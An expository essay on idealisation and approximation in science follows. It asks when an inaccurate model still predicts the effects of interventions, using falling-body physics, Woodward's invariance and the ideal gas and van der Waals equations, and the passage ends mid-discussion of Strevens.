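# Idealisation and approximate abstraction in science: what makes an approximate model useful for intervention

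## What idealisation, approximation, abstraction and intervention mean

Idealisation, in the philosophy of science, is the deliberate use of false assumptions to describe something real. Physicists calculate with frictionless planes, economists with perfectly rational buyers, and ecologists with infinite populations. Much of the philosophical literature is about how such descriptions can explain anything. A more practical question is how a model known to be inaccurate can be used to predict what will happen if people act. Sánchez-Dorado (2025), in *Abstraction as Strategy for Worldmaking*, treats this as the more pressing question, because governments and engineers base policies and practical interventions on models that misrepresent their subjects.

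An approximate model is useful for intervention if it stays close enough to the system when somebody changes it. A model can be close to a system that nobody touches and still be far from the same system after a change, as a formula from elementary mechanics shows.

### A falling body

A model's target system is the real thing that the model describes. Scientists and philosophers often use "approximation" and "idealisation" interchangeably, but Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, distinguishes them. He defines an approximation as an inexact description of the target system, and an idealisation as a second system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties give an inexact description of the first. (Most writers also use "idealisation" for the false assumptions that describe the second system.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* illustrates the difference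 with a pendulum on a wall. Saying that it swings with a period of roughly two seconds is an approximation, while treating it as a point mass on a weightless string is an idealisation, because the reasoning is about a second, imaginary pendulum.

Norton's own example is a body of unit mass that falls from rest through a weakly resisting medium. Gravity accelerates it at a rate g, and the medium slows it in proportion to its speed v, with a friction coefficient k:

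dv/dt = g − kv

The solution is

v(t) = (g/k)(1 − exp(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + gk²t³/6 − …

When k is small and the fall has only just begun, the first term of the series, v = gt, describes the speed almost exactly. It is then an approximation, an inexact statement about the body in its medium. Norton "promotes" it to an idealisation by introducing a fictional body of the same mass that falls under the same gravity in a vacuum, where the formula is exactly true. An idealisation can always be demoted to an approximation by dropping the fictional body and keeping the formula, but promotion sometimes fails. For example, an exponential growth law fits a colony of bacteria better as the colony grows, but an infinite colony does not obey it in any useful sense, because the law would only equate infinity with infinity.

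Suppose that g is 9.8 metres per second squared and k is 0.1 per second.

| Time (s) | Speed with resistance (m/s) | Speed from v = gt (m/s) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.33 | 9.8 | 5% |
| 3 | 25.4 | 29.4 | 16% |
| 10 | 61.9 | 98 | 58% |
| 30 | 93.1 | 294 | 216% |

While kt is small, the proportional error is about kt/2. After that it grows without limit, because resistance keeps the real body's speed below g/k, or 98 metres per second, while gt keeps rising. Norton declines to fix a threshold for a good approximation, and remarks that an error of 10 per cent may be fine in one context and egregious in another.

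Now let the falling body be a parachutist who opens the canopy after ten seconds, and suppose that this raises k from 0.1 to 2. Mass and gravity stay as they were. By the full equation the limiting speed drops from 98 to 4.9 metres per second, and one second after the canopy opens the parachutist has slowed from 62 to about 12.6. The formula v = gt gives 107.8 at that moment, with or without a parachute. (Drag on a real parachutist grows more nearly with the square of the speed, so these figures belong to Norton's medium and not to the sky. The "full" equation is an idealisation too.)

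This failure differs in kind from the errors in the table, which shrink if the medium is thinner. With k at 0.001, the simple formula is only 0.05 per cent too high after one second. But v = gt contains no k, so however well it fits the undisturbed fall, it implies that changing the resistance, for example by opening a parachute, has no effect on the speed.

In a more everyday example from Norton, a clay brick can stand in for a wooden block to show how the block stacks, but not how it floats. A builder who has only ever stacked blocks would have no reason to suspect that the brick is a poor substitute in water.

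### Omission and misstatement

In *Abstractions, Idealizations, and Evolutionary Biology*, Godfrey-Smith (2006) distinguishes two ways of describing a system. Abstraction leaves features out but still gives a literally true description. Idealisation treats the system as having features that it clearly lacks. The philosopher Martin Jones, whom Sánchez-Dorado quotes, calls abstraction "a matter of complete silence" about whatever the model omits. The formula v = gt could be either, depending on whether it merely leaves friction out or treats the fall as frictionless.

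The simplest models of evolution both abstract and idealise. They follow gene frequencies at a single locus (one position on a chromosome) and omit the rest of the genome, which Godfrey-Smith counts as abstraction. They also assume an infinite population and no mutation, assumptions that are false of nearly any real animal population.

Godfrey-Smith points out that omission is hard to achieve in mathematics. An equation for the speed of a falling body has to give some number, and without a friction term it gives the speed of a body without friction, even if the physicist says that friction has been set aside. The equation v = gt is therefore an idealisation when a physicist applies it to a body in air. Leaving out the body's colour is a true omission, because the speed does not depend on it.

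According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nancy Cartwright and Uskali Mäki draw the line differently, allowing an abstraction to be false when it neglects a causally relevant factor. Other critics doubt that omission and distortion can be cleanly separated. Sánchez-Dorado reports Collin Rice's argument that leaving out one feature almost always distorts another, as when a model of development omits the environment and so misdescribes what the genes contribute. Leif Hancox-Li adds that nobody can sort omissions from distortions in general without first deciding which omissions are harmless for the model's purpose. Sánchez-Dorado's own example is Marie Tharp's 1950s map of the Atlantic floor. Tharp left out the water, and drawing the seabed dry meant adding shadows that don't exist there.

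The critics seem to be right that the line moves with the purpose. Someone packing parachutes has to account for k, which someone dropping a stone from a table can ignore. But this weakens the distinction less than it might appear to, at least when the purpose is to act. Once we know which changes are under consideration, we can usually ask whether each omitted feature alters their effects. Formal theories of causal abstraction build this question in by listing the allowed changes at the start.

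Dimension reduction is a common way to discard detail. It replaces many measured variables with a few computed from them, as when a teacher averages thirty marks. The average summarises the marks accurately, but an instruction to raise it is ambiguous, because thirty small improvements and one large one can raise it by the same amount.

### Reasons for idealising

Weisberg, in *Three Kinds of Idealization*, classified idealisations by scientists' reasons for deliberately introducing falsehoods. Rohwer and Rice (2013) summarise the scheme in *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models*. In Galilean idealisation, scientists distort a system to make the calculation manageable, expecting to remove the distortion when mathematics or computers improve. In minimalist idealisation, they keep only the causal factors that make a difference to the phenomenon and don't plan to restore the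 others. In multiple-models idealisation, they build several incompatible models of one system without expecting a single best one to emerge. The US National Weather Service does this when it forecasts with three models that contradict each other.

Rohwer and Rice propose a fourth kind, for models that investigate an invented situation to learn whether something is possible at all, without aiming to represent any particular system accurately. The kind of idealisation depends on the reason for making it, so the same formula can be an example of more than one kind. Ignoring resistance was a Galilean idealisation for Galileo, who had no vacuum to experiment in. The same v = gt is minimalist when an engineer who knows k uses it because she judges that resistance makes no difference over a half-second drop.

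The Galilean reason for idealising can be tested, because someone should be able to undo a distortion that is only a convenience. Philosophers call this de-idealisation: checking or improving a model by replacing its false assumptions with more accurate ones. For the falling body, this means restoring terms of the series. Adding the second term, −gkt²/2, changes the estimate after one second from 9.8 to 9.31 metres per second, against a true value of 9.33. After ten seconds, the same term changes the estimate from 58 per cent too high to 21 per cent too low, and the third term makes it about 5 per cent too high. Corrections therefore do not always improve a model smoothly, even where the full answer is available for comparison, which it is not in most sciences.

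Philosophers disagree about whether anyone needs to de-idealise a model before relying on it. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, argue that the standard account of de-idealisation is itself too idealised. Using examples from physics, they relax the demand for closeness to a more realistic theory and identify at least three kinds of procedure for checking an idealisation.

### Setting a variable and observing it

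Whether a model has survived de-idealisation is a separate question from whether it describes the effects of an action. Answering the second question requires an account of what it means to act on a system, and the most influential one comes from the philosopher James Woodward.

A barometer's needle drops before a storm, so anyone who watches it can forecast the weather fairly well. But pushing the needle down would not bring rain, because falling air pressure causes both the low reading and the storm. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, used this example to argue that explanations rest on claims about what would happen to the outcome if something intervened on its supposed cause.

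An intervention, in rough terms, is a change that sets one variable from outside and affects the outcome only through that variable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives a later version of the definition, with four conditions. For an intervention on a variable X, when the outcome of interest is Y, they are these:

- The intervention alone fixes X, and cuts it off from whatever normally controls it. A finger holds the needle, and the air pressure no longer moves it.
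- The intervention does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. A doctor who hands out a useless pill may still speed recovery, because patients expect it to work. In that case handing out the pill is not an intervention on the drug in their blood.
- Nothing that causes the intervention also affects Y by another route. If a prankster reads the air pressure first and sets the needle to match, storms will go on following low readings, and the needle will look powerful.
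- The other causes of Y keep the values they had, apart from any that lie on the path from the intervention through X to Y.

A natural process counts as an intervention if it meets the conditions, and many deliberate human acts do not. Woodward accepts that the definition relies on causal terms and that an investigator therefore has to take some causal claims for granted to test another. This does not make the definition damagingly circular, because an investigator can check that the conditions hold without already knowing whether X affects Y.

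The computer scientist Judea Pearl has a notation that distinguishes observing something from intervening to bring it about. Suppose that storms come on 10 per cent of days, and on 50 per cent of the days when the barometer reads low. For someone who has only looked at the barometer and seen a low reading, the probability of a storm is P(storm | low reading), which is 0.5. For someone who has forced the needle down, it is P(storm | do(low reading)), which is 0.1, the same as the overall rate. Observing the barometer for longer would not turn the first probability into the second.

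People can act on a relation only if it is what Woodward calls invariant, meaning that it continues to hold when interventions change the variables in it. A relation can easily be stable in other ways without being invariant. "All the coins in my pocket are dimes" stays true however the weather changes, but it is not invariant, because a penny dropped into the pocket does not become a dime.

Invariance also comes in degrees. Woodward considers an equation that gives a plant's height as a sum of contributions from fertiliser and water. Within a modest range, a gardener who adds fertiliser may get the extra height the equation implies. Enough fertiliser will break the relation, and so will heating the plant to 1000°C. Woodward does not think this disqualifies the equation, since Coulomb's law of electric force also fails at very small distances. An equation can explain what happens inside its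 range even if nobody knows where the range ends. That seems fair for explanation, but it is less reassuring for someone about to intervene, because the intervention may itself push the system outside that range.

### Two models that agree until someone acts

A careful statistical model does not avoid the problem that the barometer's crude correlation has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two models that imply exactly the same correlations among all the measured variables but predict different results for the same intervention.

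With some invented numbers and plants, the example runs as follows. Let X be the fertiliser a tomato plant receives, Y its leaf area and Z the weight of its fruit, and let U and V stand for all the other influences. In the first model, fertiliser increases leaf area, and both increase fruit:

Y = 2X + U
Z = X + 3Y + V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives another model:

Y = 2X + U
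Z = 7X + W, where W = 3U + V

Any measurements of unclipped plants that fit one pair of equations also fit the other, so no amount of such data can distinguish the two models. Both also predict that one more unit of fertiliser adds 7 to the fruit. Their predictions differ if a gardener clips away one unit of leaf and changes nothing else about the plant. The first model predicts that the fruit falls by 3, while the second predicts no change, because leaf area does not appear in its equation for fruit. A gardener who never intends to clip the plants can use either model.

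The same test applies to the falling body. After one second, v = gt gives a speed that is 5 per cent too high, an error many people would accept. If k doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 before the fall begins, the full equation gives a speed after one second that is 0.44 metres per second lower, while v = gt gives the same speed as before. The formula therefore misses the whole effect of the change, even though its error in the speed was only 5 per cent. Restoring one term of the series gives a usable answer, because that term contains k. The two-term formula gives a drop of 0.49 metres per second, which is about 10 per cent too large.

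A formula can also describe a fall badly but correctly predict the proportional effect of an intervention. After ten seconds, v = gt is 58 per cent too high. Yet if g is reduced to a sixth of its value and k is unchanged, both formulas give a sixth of the original speed, because both are proportional to g. So v = gt gets the proportional effect exactly right. Moving the body to the Moon would not test this fairly, because it would remove the air as well as most of the gravity, and so change k too. Dropping the body there inside a sealed tank of the same air would come much closer to meeting Woodward's conditions.

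## The ideal gas law as a guide to changing a gas

Unlike v = gt, which has no term for air resistance, the ideal gas law has a term for everything that people ordinarily change about a gas (its pressure, volume, temperature and amount). At atmospheric pressure it is usually accurate to within one per cent. But it often doesn't determine what an action will do. It also implies that compressed gas keeps its temperature when it escapes through a valve, whereas real gases change temperature, an effect on which a whole industry depends.

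### From Boyle's law to PV = nRT

In the 1660s Robert Boyle trapped air in the closed end of a bent glass tube and poured mercury into the open end. When the pressure doubled, the volume halved, so their product stayed the same. This is true only at a constant temperature. Around 1800 Jacques Charles and Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac found that a gas at constant pressure expands in proportion to its temperature, counted from what is now called absolute zero. Amedeo Avogadro proposed in 1811 that equal volumes of different gases, at the same temperature and pressure, contain equal numbers of molecules. Émile Clapeyron joined Boyle's result to Gay-Lussac's in 1834, and with Avogadro's idea added, the law became

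PV = nRT

Here P is the pressure, V the volume, n the amount of gas in moles, and T the temperature in kelvins, measured from absolute zero. R is a constant, 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin, and is the same for every gas.

In kinetic theory, the law follows from the motion of molecules. The derivation starts with a cubic box of side L that contains N molecules, each of mass m.

1. A molecule flies at a wall with speed u and bounces straight back. Its momentum reverses, so the wall receives 2mu. *False assumption: the wall is perfectly smooth and the bounce loses no energy.* Real walls consist of jostling molecules that give and take energy, although the exchanges balance out when the wall and the gas are equally warm.
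2. The molecule crosses the box and returns, a distance of 2L, and hits the same wall again after a time 2L/u. *False assumption: molecules are points.* A molecule with a radius turns round before its centre reaches the wall, and the other molecules take up some of the room. *False assumption: molecules exert no forces on one another.* Otherwise the speed would change on the way.
3. The average force on the wall is the momentum per hit divided by the time between hits, which is mu²/L. Adding up all N molecules and dividing by the wall's area, L², gives P = Nm⟨u²⟩/V, where the angle brackets stand for an average.
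4. The molecules move at random, so no direction is special, and the average of u² is a third of the average squared speed ⟨v²⟩. Therefore PV = Nm⟨v²⟩/3.
5. Temperature measures the average energy of this motion: m⟨v²⟩/2 = 3kT/2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Substituting gives PV = NkT, which is PV = nRT with the molecules counted one by one instead of in moles.

No real gas meets these conditions, and textbooks disagree about when the law can be used. Jones (2013), in *Don't Blame the Idealizations*, compares several of them. One limits the law to gases of low density. Another calls it valid for any pressure, volume and temperature, while a chemistry text applies it to real gases at around one atmosphere or less and near room temperature. Jones argues that such limits are part of what the law states, so its false assumptions are not to blame when it misrepresents a gas. For someone about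 to compress a gas, knowing the limits matters more than deciding whether the assumptions are to blame, and a student with only the second textbook would not learn them.

### Two corrections, tested on carbon dioxide

In 1873 Johannes Diderik van der Waals replaced the two assumptions in step 2 with something closer to the truth. For one mole of gas, the van der Waals equation is

(P + a/V²)(V − b) = RT

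The constant b corrects for the size of the molecules by subtracting the space that each makes unavailable to the others. If the molecules were hard spheres, b would be four times their total volume, because the centres of two spheres can't be closer than one diameter.

The constant a corrects for attraction between molecules. A molecule about to hit the wall has neighbours behind it and none in front, so they pull it back and it strikes more gently. A denser gas has more neighbours pulling on each molecule and more molecules striking the wall, so the loss of pressure grows with the square of the density, as a/V².

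Both constants differ from gas to gas. Physicists can find them without measuring molecules. Lecture notes from the University of Texas derive them from the critical point, the highest temperature and pressure at which a substance has distinct liquid and gas phases. For carbon dioxide, the engineering site ChemEnggCalc lists a as 0.364 Pa m⁶/mol² and b as 0.00004267 m³/mol, or about 43 cubic centimetres per mole.

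One mole of carbon dioxide at 300 K is at roughly atmospheric pressure in a 25-litre vessel and at more than twenty times that pressure in a one-litre vessel.

| Volume of one mole at 300 K | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals equation | Real carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 litres | 0.998 bar | 0.994 bar | 0.993 bar |
| 1 litre | 24.9 bar | 22.4 bar | 22.0 bar |

In 25 litres, the pressures given by the ideal gas law and the van der Waals equation differ by 0.4 per cent. In one litre, the ideal law gives a pressure 11 per cent higher than the van der Waals equation does and 13 per cent higher than that of the real gas, while the van der Waals pressure is less than 2 per cent too high. Molecular size alone would raise the pressure in the smaller vessel to 26.1 bar, but attraction between molecules lowers it by 3.6 bar. The ideal law ignores both effects, and the resulting errors partly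 cancel.

The figures for the real gas come from what are known as virial coefficients. Chemists write the departure from the ideal law as a series in the density,

PV/RT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + …

and find B, C and so on by experiment. For carbon dioxide at 300 K, B is about −122 cubic centimetres per mole. The van der Waals equation implies a value of b − a/RT, or −103, which is about five-sixths of the real correction.

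Much better descriptions than the ideal gas law are available when needed. Span and Wagner (1996), in *A New Equation of State for Carbon Dioxide Covering the Fluid Region*, fitted a far longer equation to measurements, and it became the standard reference. *Nonadditive three body potential and third to eighth virial coefficients of carbon dioxide* (2019) instead calculates the virial coefficients from the forces between molecules. At densities where the series converges, the resulting pressures mostly agree with Span and Wagner's to within half a per cent, so the ideal law's errors come from the molecular forces and sizes it leaves out. Lemmon, Harvey and Hellmann (2026), in *Alternative Fundamental Equation of State for Fluid Carbon Dioxide*, have since offered a replacement for the reference equation. Its main advantage is a more efficient structure, which makes it run 1.5 to 2 times as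 fast.

### Halving the volume

These comparisons all concern a gas at rest in a vessel. Now suppose a cylinder holds nitrogen at 300 K, and a piston compresses the gas to half its volume. If the piston moves slowly and the cylinder stands in a large water bath, heat escapes as fast as the compression produces it, so the temperature stays at 300 K and the pressure doubles. If the piston moves too quickly for heat to escape, the pressure rises by a factor of about 2.6.

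The larger figure comes from the energy that the piston supplies. Reducing the volume slightly does work on the gas equal to the pressure times the reduction, and without any loss of heat all of that work goes into the molecules. Nitrogen molecules have two atoms each and can tumble as well as fly, so a mole of them needs (5/2)R joules for each degree of warming. For one mole, then,

(5/2)R dT = −P dV = −(RT/V) dV

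The solution is that T multiplied by V^(2/5) stays constant. Halving the volume multiplies the temperature by 2^0.4, or 1.32, and takes the nitrogen from 300 K to 396 K. The gas law then gives a pressure 2 × 1.32 = 2.64 times the original. (The push also has to be slow compared with the speed of sound, or the gas will not have a single pressure on the way.)

PV = nRT is true at the end of both compressions. But a person who knows only the new volume has one equation and two unknowns, the pressure and the temperature. The missing equation depends on how well the walls conduct heat and how fast the piston moves, and neither appears in the law.

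Expansion shows the same thing, because "double the volume" can describe two actions that leave the gas at different temperatures. An insulated mole of nitrogen that doubles its volume by driving a piston outwards cools from 300 K to 227 K. If somebody instead opens a tap and lets the gas rush into an empty vessel of equal size, it does no work because it has nothing to push against, and an ideal gas would finish at 300 K.

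Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, discuss a dependence of this kind in Woodward's equation for the height of a plant. Dumping a large quantity of water on the plant on the last day of the season will not make it grow as much as spreading the same quantity over the months would have. They conclude that total water is too coarse a variable and suggest replacing it with the amount given each week.

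For Boyle's law, the corresponding repair is to include the temperature. "Pressure times volume is constant" fails in the fast compression, but PV = nRT still holds. The more general law is harder to use for an intervention, however. Where Boyle's law applies, we can calculate the new pressure from the new volume alone, whereas PV = nRT also requires the new temperature, which we have to find by other means.

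Sometimes the physical setup determines how a gas will respond to heating. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, describes a gas in a rigid container connected to a heat source. The volume and amount of gas cannot change, so the pressure depends only on the temperature, and heating the gas from 300 K to 360 K raises the pressure by a fifth. Woodward counts this as an explanation of the rise because the same equation can be used to calculate what the pressure would have been at any other temperature.

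### Changing the temperature and nothing else

It would be stranger to try to raise the temperature to 360 K while keeping the pressure, volume and amount of gas fixed. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, doubt that such an intervention is meaningful. This is one of their reasons for giving every causal model a list of allowed interventions.

The request is flawed because, as the derivation from kinetic theory shows, the velocities of the molecules determine both the temperature of the gas and the force on the walls. A full description of the gas gives the position and velocity of every molecule. Speeding up the molecules in an unchanged box raises the temperature and the pressure together, so nobody could adjust one without the other. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) treats the relation between molecular velocities,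 temperature and pressure as a constraint rather than a causal relation, like the relation between a weight in pounds and the same weight in kilograms.

Standard causal models handle such constraints badly. They give each variable its own equation, and an intervention deletes the equation of the variable it sets. Blom, Bongers and Mooij (2018), in *Beyond Structural Causal Models*, work through the consequences for an ideal gas in a fixed volume. A standard model needs two copies of the gas law, one giving pressure from temperature and one giving temperature from pressure. Setting both variables at once deletes both copies, so the model has a solution for any pair of values, including pairs that violate the law.

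To prevent this, Blom and colleagues label each constraint with the interventions under which it still holds. The gas law holds under all of them, so the model has no solution when someone sets both temperature and pressure, unless the chosen values satisfy the law. That seems right, because a model that returned a number here would mislead its user.

Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock go further and let the modeller state which other variables may change when one is set. They illustrate this with a point on graph paper. Changing its horizontal coordinate could mean sliding the point sideways, moving it along the line that joins it to the origin, or rotating it around the origin, depending on which of its other coordinates stays fixed.

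The same device turns "raise the temperature to 360 K" into a definite instruction. If the pressure may change, one mole of nitrogen stays in its rigid container, its pressure rises by 20 per cent, and the heating takes about 1,250 joules. If the volume may change, the nitrogen expands by 20 per cent, pushing out a piston against a steady pressure. This takes about 1,750 joules, because the gas also has to push back its surroundings.

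### Letting the gas through a valve

None of these difficulties has anything to do with the size of molecules or the forces between them, so a real gas would raise them too. The forces that the ideal gas law neglects matter a great deal in throttling, which means forcing gas steadily through an insulated narrow valve or porous plug, so that it comes out at a lower pressure. In the mid-nineteenth century, James Joule and William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) discovered that the gas usually comes out at a different temperature. Maytal and Pfotenhauer's *The Joule-Thomson Effect, Its Inversion and Other Expansions* records that the two men measured the effect in air, nitrogen, oxygen, carbon dioxide, hydrogen, and mixtures of air and carbon dioxide.

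A physics handout, the University of Oxford's *Real gas expansions* (2014), sets out the balance of energy. The gas behind a given mole pushes it into the plug and does work P₁V₁ on it. On the far side, the mole pushes the gas ahead of it and does work P₂V₂. No heat enters or leaves, so its internal energy U changes by the difference:

U₂ − U₁ = P₁V₁ − P₂V₂

It follows that U + PV, a quantity known as the enthalpy, is the same on both sides of the plug.

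The University of Mainz's *Physical Chemistry Lab Course* notes that the internal energy of an ideal gas depends only on its temperature. The molecules exert no forces on one another, so their energy doesn't depend on how far apart they are. PV also depends only on temperature, because it equals RT. Enthalpy is the sum of internal energy and PV, so it too depends only on temperature. Since the enthalpy of the gas stays the same as it passes through the valve, its temperature does too.

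Real molecules attract one another, and spreading them out takes energy, which comes out of their motion and cools the gas. The room that the molecules take up has the opposite effect and tends to warm it. For a van der Waals gas at low pressure, the Oxford handout gives the fall in temperature per unit fall in pressure as

μ = (1/Cp)(2a/RT − b)

where Cp is the heat that warms one mole by one degree at constant pressure. If a and b are zero, so is μ.

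For carbon dioxide at 300 K, the formula gives a cooling of 0.67 K per bar, using ChemEnggCalc's value of 36.94 joules per mole per kelvin for Cp. PHYWE's *Joule-Thomson effect*, a manual for teaching laboratories, reports a measured cooling of 1.08 ± 0.05 K per bar. For nitrogen, the formula gives 0.24 K per bar, and the measured value was 0.25 ± 0.03.

The formula works well for nitrogen but underestimates the effect in carbon dioxide by more than a third, even though the van der Waals equation gave the pressure of carbon dioxide to within 2 per cent. This is because μ depends on both the virial coefficient B and how fast B changes with temperature. Near 300 K, the B of carbon dioxide rises by about 0.9 cubic centimetres per mole for each degree, but the van der Waals equation predicts a rise of only 0.5. An equation can give nearly the right value for a quantity and still be badly wrong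 about its rate of change, which often determines the effect of an action.

Carl von Linde built an air liquefier on this effect in 1895. A compressor raises the pressure of the air, which then expands through a valve to about one atmosphere and cools. At 0.25 K per bar, a drop of 100 bar cools nitrogen by only about 25 degrees, but nitrogen must reach 77 K to liquefy at atmospheric pressure. Linde passed the cold exhaust through a heat exchanger to cool the incoming air, then returned the exhaust to the compressor. Each round of air therefore reaches the valve colder than the last, and the same drop in pressure cools it more, because μ grows as the temperature falls. Eventually some of the air liquefies.

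At room temperature and atmospheric pressure, the ideal gas law gives the pressure of nitrogen to within about 0.02 per cent. Few scientific models are that accurate, but an engineer who relied on this one would conclude that Linde's machine could not work.

The van der Waals formula correctly implies that throttling can also warm a gas. The term 2a/RT shrinks as the temperature rises, and above a certain temperature b outweighs it. The formula gives this maximum inversion temperature as 2a/Rb, and the Oxford handout lists it for five gases.

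| Gas | Maximum inversion temperature (K) | Van der Waals formula (K) |
|---|---|---|
| Helium | 43 | about 35 |
| Hydrogen | 204 | about 220 |
| Nitrogen | 607 | about 850 |
| Argon | 794 | about 1,020 |
| Carbon dioxide | 1,275 | about 2,050 |

Hydrogen and helium at room temperature are above their inversion temperatures and come out of the valve warmer than they went in. Anyone who wants to liquefy them this way has to cool them first by some other method. The van der Waals equation correctly predicts that they need this cooling, even though its inversion temperatures are rough.

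### Explanatory depth as range of invariance

The van der Waals equation seems better than the ideal gas law in a way that goes beyond accuracy, and Hitchcock and Woodward try to explain how. They start from the intuition that some explanations are deeper than others. They accept that deeper explanations use more general laws, but only for one kind of generality. Covering more objects does not by itself make a law deeper. If somebody joined Galileo's law of falling bodies to the gas law with an "and", the resulting law would cover both stones and gases, but it would explain the fall of a stone no better than Galileo's law alone.

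They mean generality across other possible states of the same system. Newton's theory explains a fall more deeply than Galileo's law because it includes the planet's mass and radius, and so gives the time of the fall if those were different. They propose that one generalisation explains more deeply than another if it is invariant under a wider range of interventions. They give the van der Waals equation as an example of a deeper generalisation than the ideal gas law. Woodward had explained in 2000 that the van der Waals equation holds wherever the ideal gas law does, and also under some conditions where the ideal gas law fails because the molecules' attraction or volume has become important.

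The pressures of carbon dioxide at 300 K and the valve at room temperature bear this out. But the van der Waals equation does not hold quite everywhere the ideal law does. Near 715 K, the effects of molecular attraction and size almost exactly cancel in carbon dioxide, and the coefficient B is close to zero. The pressure of a mole in one litre is then within a few tenths of a per cent of the ideal law's value, while the van der Waals equation gives a pressure nearly 2 per cent too low.

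Whether the ranking holds depends on how much error the user will tolerate. At a tolerance of 3 per cent, the van der Waals equation passes at both temperatures in the one-litre vessel and the ideal law passes only at 715 K. At 1 per cent, the ideal law still passes at 715 K but the van der Waals equation fails. For a mole in five litres at 300 K, the ideal law is 2.5 per cent too high and the van der Waals equation only 0.4 per cent, so at the 1 per cent tolerance only the latter passes, and neither equation's range contains the other's. Hitchcock and Woodward allow that a generalisation need only be approximately true within its range, but comparing ranges then means little until someone states how much error is acceptable.

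Throttling nitrogen at 700 K is a sharper exception. The gas is then above its real inversion temperature but below the one that the van der Waals formula gives, so the formula predicts that it will cool. The ideal law predicts no change in temperature. The real gas warms slightly, so the cruder ideal law is closer to the truth for this one action.

Treating a and b as extra variables does not seem to justify the ranking. Hitchcock and Woodward regard making a hidden dependence explicit as perhaps the most fundamental way of deepening an explanation, and the van der Waals equation does show how the pressure depends on molecular attraction and size. But nobody can increase the attraction between the molecules in a litre of carbon dioxide. One can only replace the gas with a different one. Woodward's definition of an intervention requires that the same individual could have had another value,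 and he doubts that anyone has a coherent idea of changing a raven into a trout. Swapping carbon dioxide for nitrogen likewise seems closer to replacing an individual than to changing one. If so, the advantage of the van der Waals equation has to come from the temperatures and volumes at which it holds.

By that measure, though, Span and Wagner's equation is the deepest of these. It covers carbon dioxide from its triple point (about 217 K) to 1,100 K and at pressures up to 800 megapascals (8,000 bar). Within those limits, an engineer can change the temperature or the volume almost at will and still get the right pressure. The equation applies to no other substance, but Hitchcock and Woodward hold that covering more systems does not add depth. They also say that depth has several dimensions and can conflict with accuracy, as when a rule based on direct observation fits its own field better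 than a deeper theory does. Span and Wagner's equation is still an awkward case for them, because it has both the wider range of invariance and the greater accuracy. Their standard leads to the right equation for running a plant, but it is harder to accept as a standard of explanation, because two constants with a physical meaning seem to explain more about why a gas departs from the ideal law than a long list of fitted coefficients does.

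## How false assumptions about molecules can explain a real gas

When a piston slowly halves the volume of a gas at a steady temperature, each molecule has half as far to travel between the piston and the far end, so it hits the piston twice as often and the pressure doubles. Most physics teachers would accept this as an explanation of Boyle's law. The explanation treats molecules as points that exert no forces on one another, although no real molecules are like this.

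Philosophers have argued for more than forty years about whether and how that assumption helps to explain why a gas pushes harder when squeezed. The question is hard because scientists still explain gases with PV = nRT, although they have had better equations since 1873, and because the forces that the explanation ignores do matter in a dense gas. Halving the volume of a mole of carbon dioxide at 300 K from 25 litres to 12.5 raises its pressure by a factor of 1.99. Halving it from one litre to half a litre raises the pressure by a factor of only about 1.76, because the crowded molecules attract one another more strongly. At about 67 bar the gas starts to condense, and further squeezing does not raise the pressure until it is all liquid.

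### False laws and successful corrections

Cartwright (1983), in *How the Laws of Physics Lie*, denied that the laws physicists use to explain things are true. In one of the book's essays, *Do the Laws of Physics State the Facts?*, she opposed a belief so common that it had no name, that laws of nature describe facts about reality. She called it the "facticity view". One of her examples was Snell's law, which gives the angle at which light bends as it enters a new material. An optics textbook states the law without qualification on page 21, then some 500 pages later restricts it to materials whose optical properties are the same in every direction.

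Cartwright thought this was typical. Most scientific explanations rely on laws that hold only if nothing interferes, and scientists use these laws knowing that they are false. An explanation has to bring many different cases under one principle, and she saw no reason to expect the principles that do this best to be true. By this reasoning, the assumption that molecules are points helps to explain the pressure of a gas, because it lets physicists treat nitrogen and helium alike, but its success is no evidence that it is true. She still believed that things like molecules exist, but her grounds were well-tested causal claims about particular physical processes, not the laws.

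Ernan McMullin replied in 1985 that explanation and truth are more closely connected than this. *Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind* (Bakshi, 2022) quotes the main steps of his argument. A scientist leaves out parts of a complicated system to get a workable model, then adds them back. McMullin held that adding them back can succeed only if the simplified model already captures how the real object is built. If gases did not consist of small moving bodies, there would be no reason why correcting for the size of those bodies should improve the model.

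The gas law was one of McMullin's examples, and it fits his account well. Van der Waals replaced point molecules with ones that have size and attract each other, and the error in the pressure of carbon dioxide in a one-litre vessel fell from 13 per cent to less than 2 per cent. McMullin also distrusted corrections without a theoretical reason, however well the corrected model predicts. That may be why van der Waals's two constants seem to explain more than the many fitted coefficients in Span and Wagner's equation, which predicts far better.

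Bakshi calls McMullin's inference "a cheap way out", and the history of the Bohr atom gives some support to that complaint. Even if the inference is sound, it doesn't show that the falsity of the assumption is useful. It treats ignoring the forces as an omission that later corrections will fix. This accounts for the dense gas, but it means that a physicist who knows the van der Waals equation would have no reason except convenience to explain the pressure in a tyre with PV = nRT.

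### Factors that make no difference

Michael Strevens, in his 2008 book *Depth*, gave a better reason for keeping the simple law. Weatherson, in *Explanation, Idealisation and the Goldilocks Problem*, introduces Strevens's theory with the example of Sam, who is vomiting after eating a carton of raw eggs. "Sam ate raw eggs bought at midday" is too detailed to be the best explanation, because eggs bought at any hour would have had the same effect. Strevens starts from true premises that lead to the event by steps matching its real causes, then weakens them as far as he can while the event still follows, which removes the hour of purchase.

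"Sam ate raw eggs or drank a bottle of vodka" is weaker still, and the vomiting follows from it too. Strevens excludes it by requiring the possible causal routes to form a continuous range. No series of small steps leads from poisoning by eggs to poisoning by vodka. The factors that remain are the ones that made a difference.

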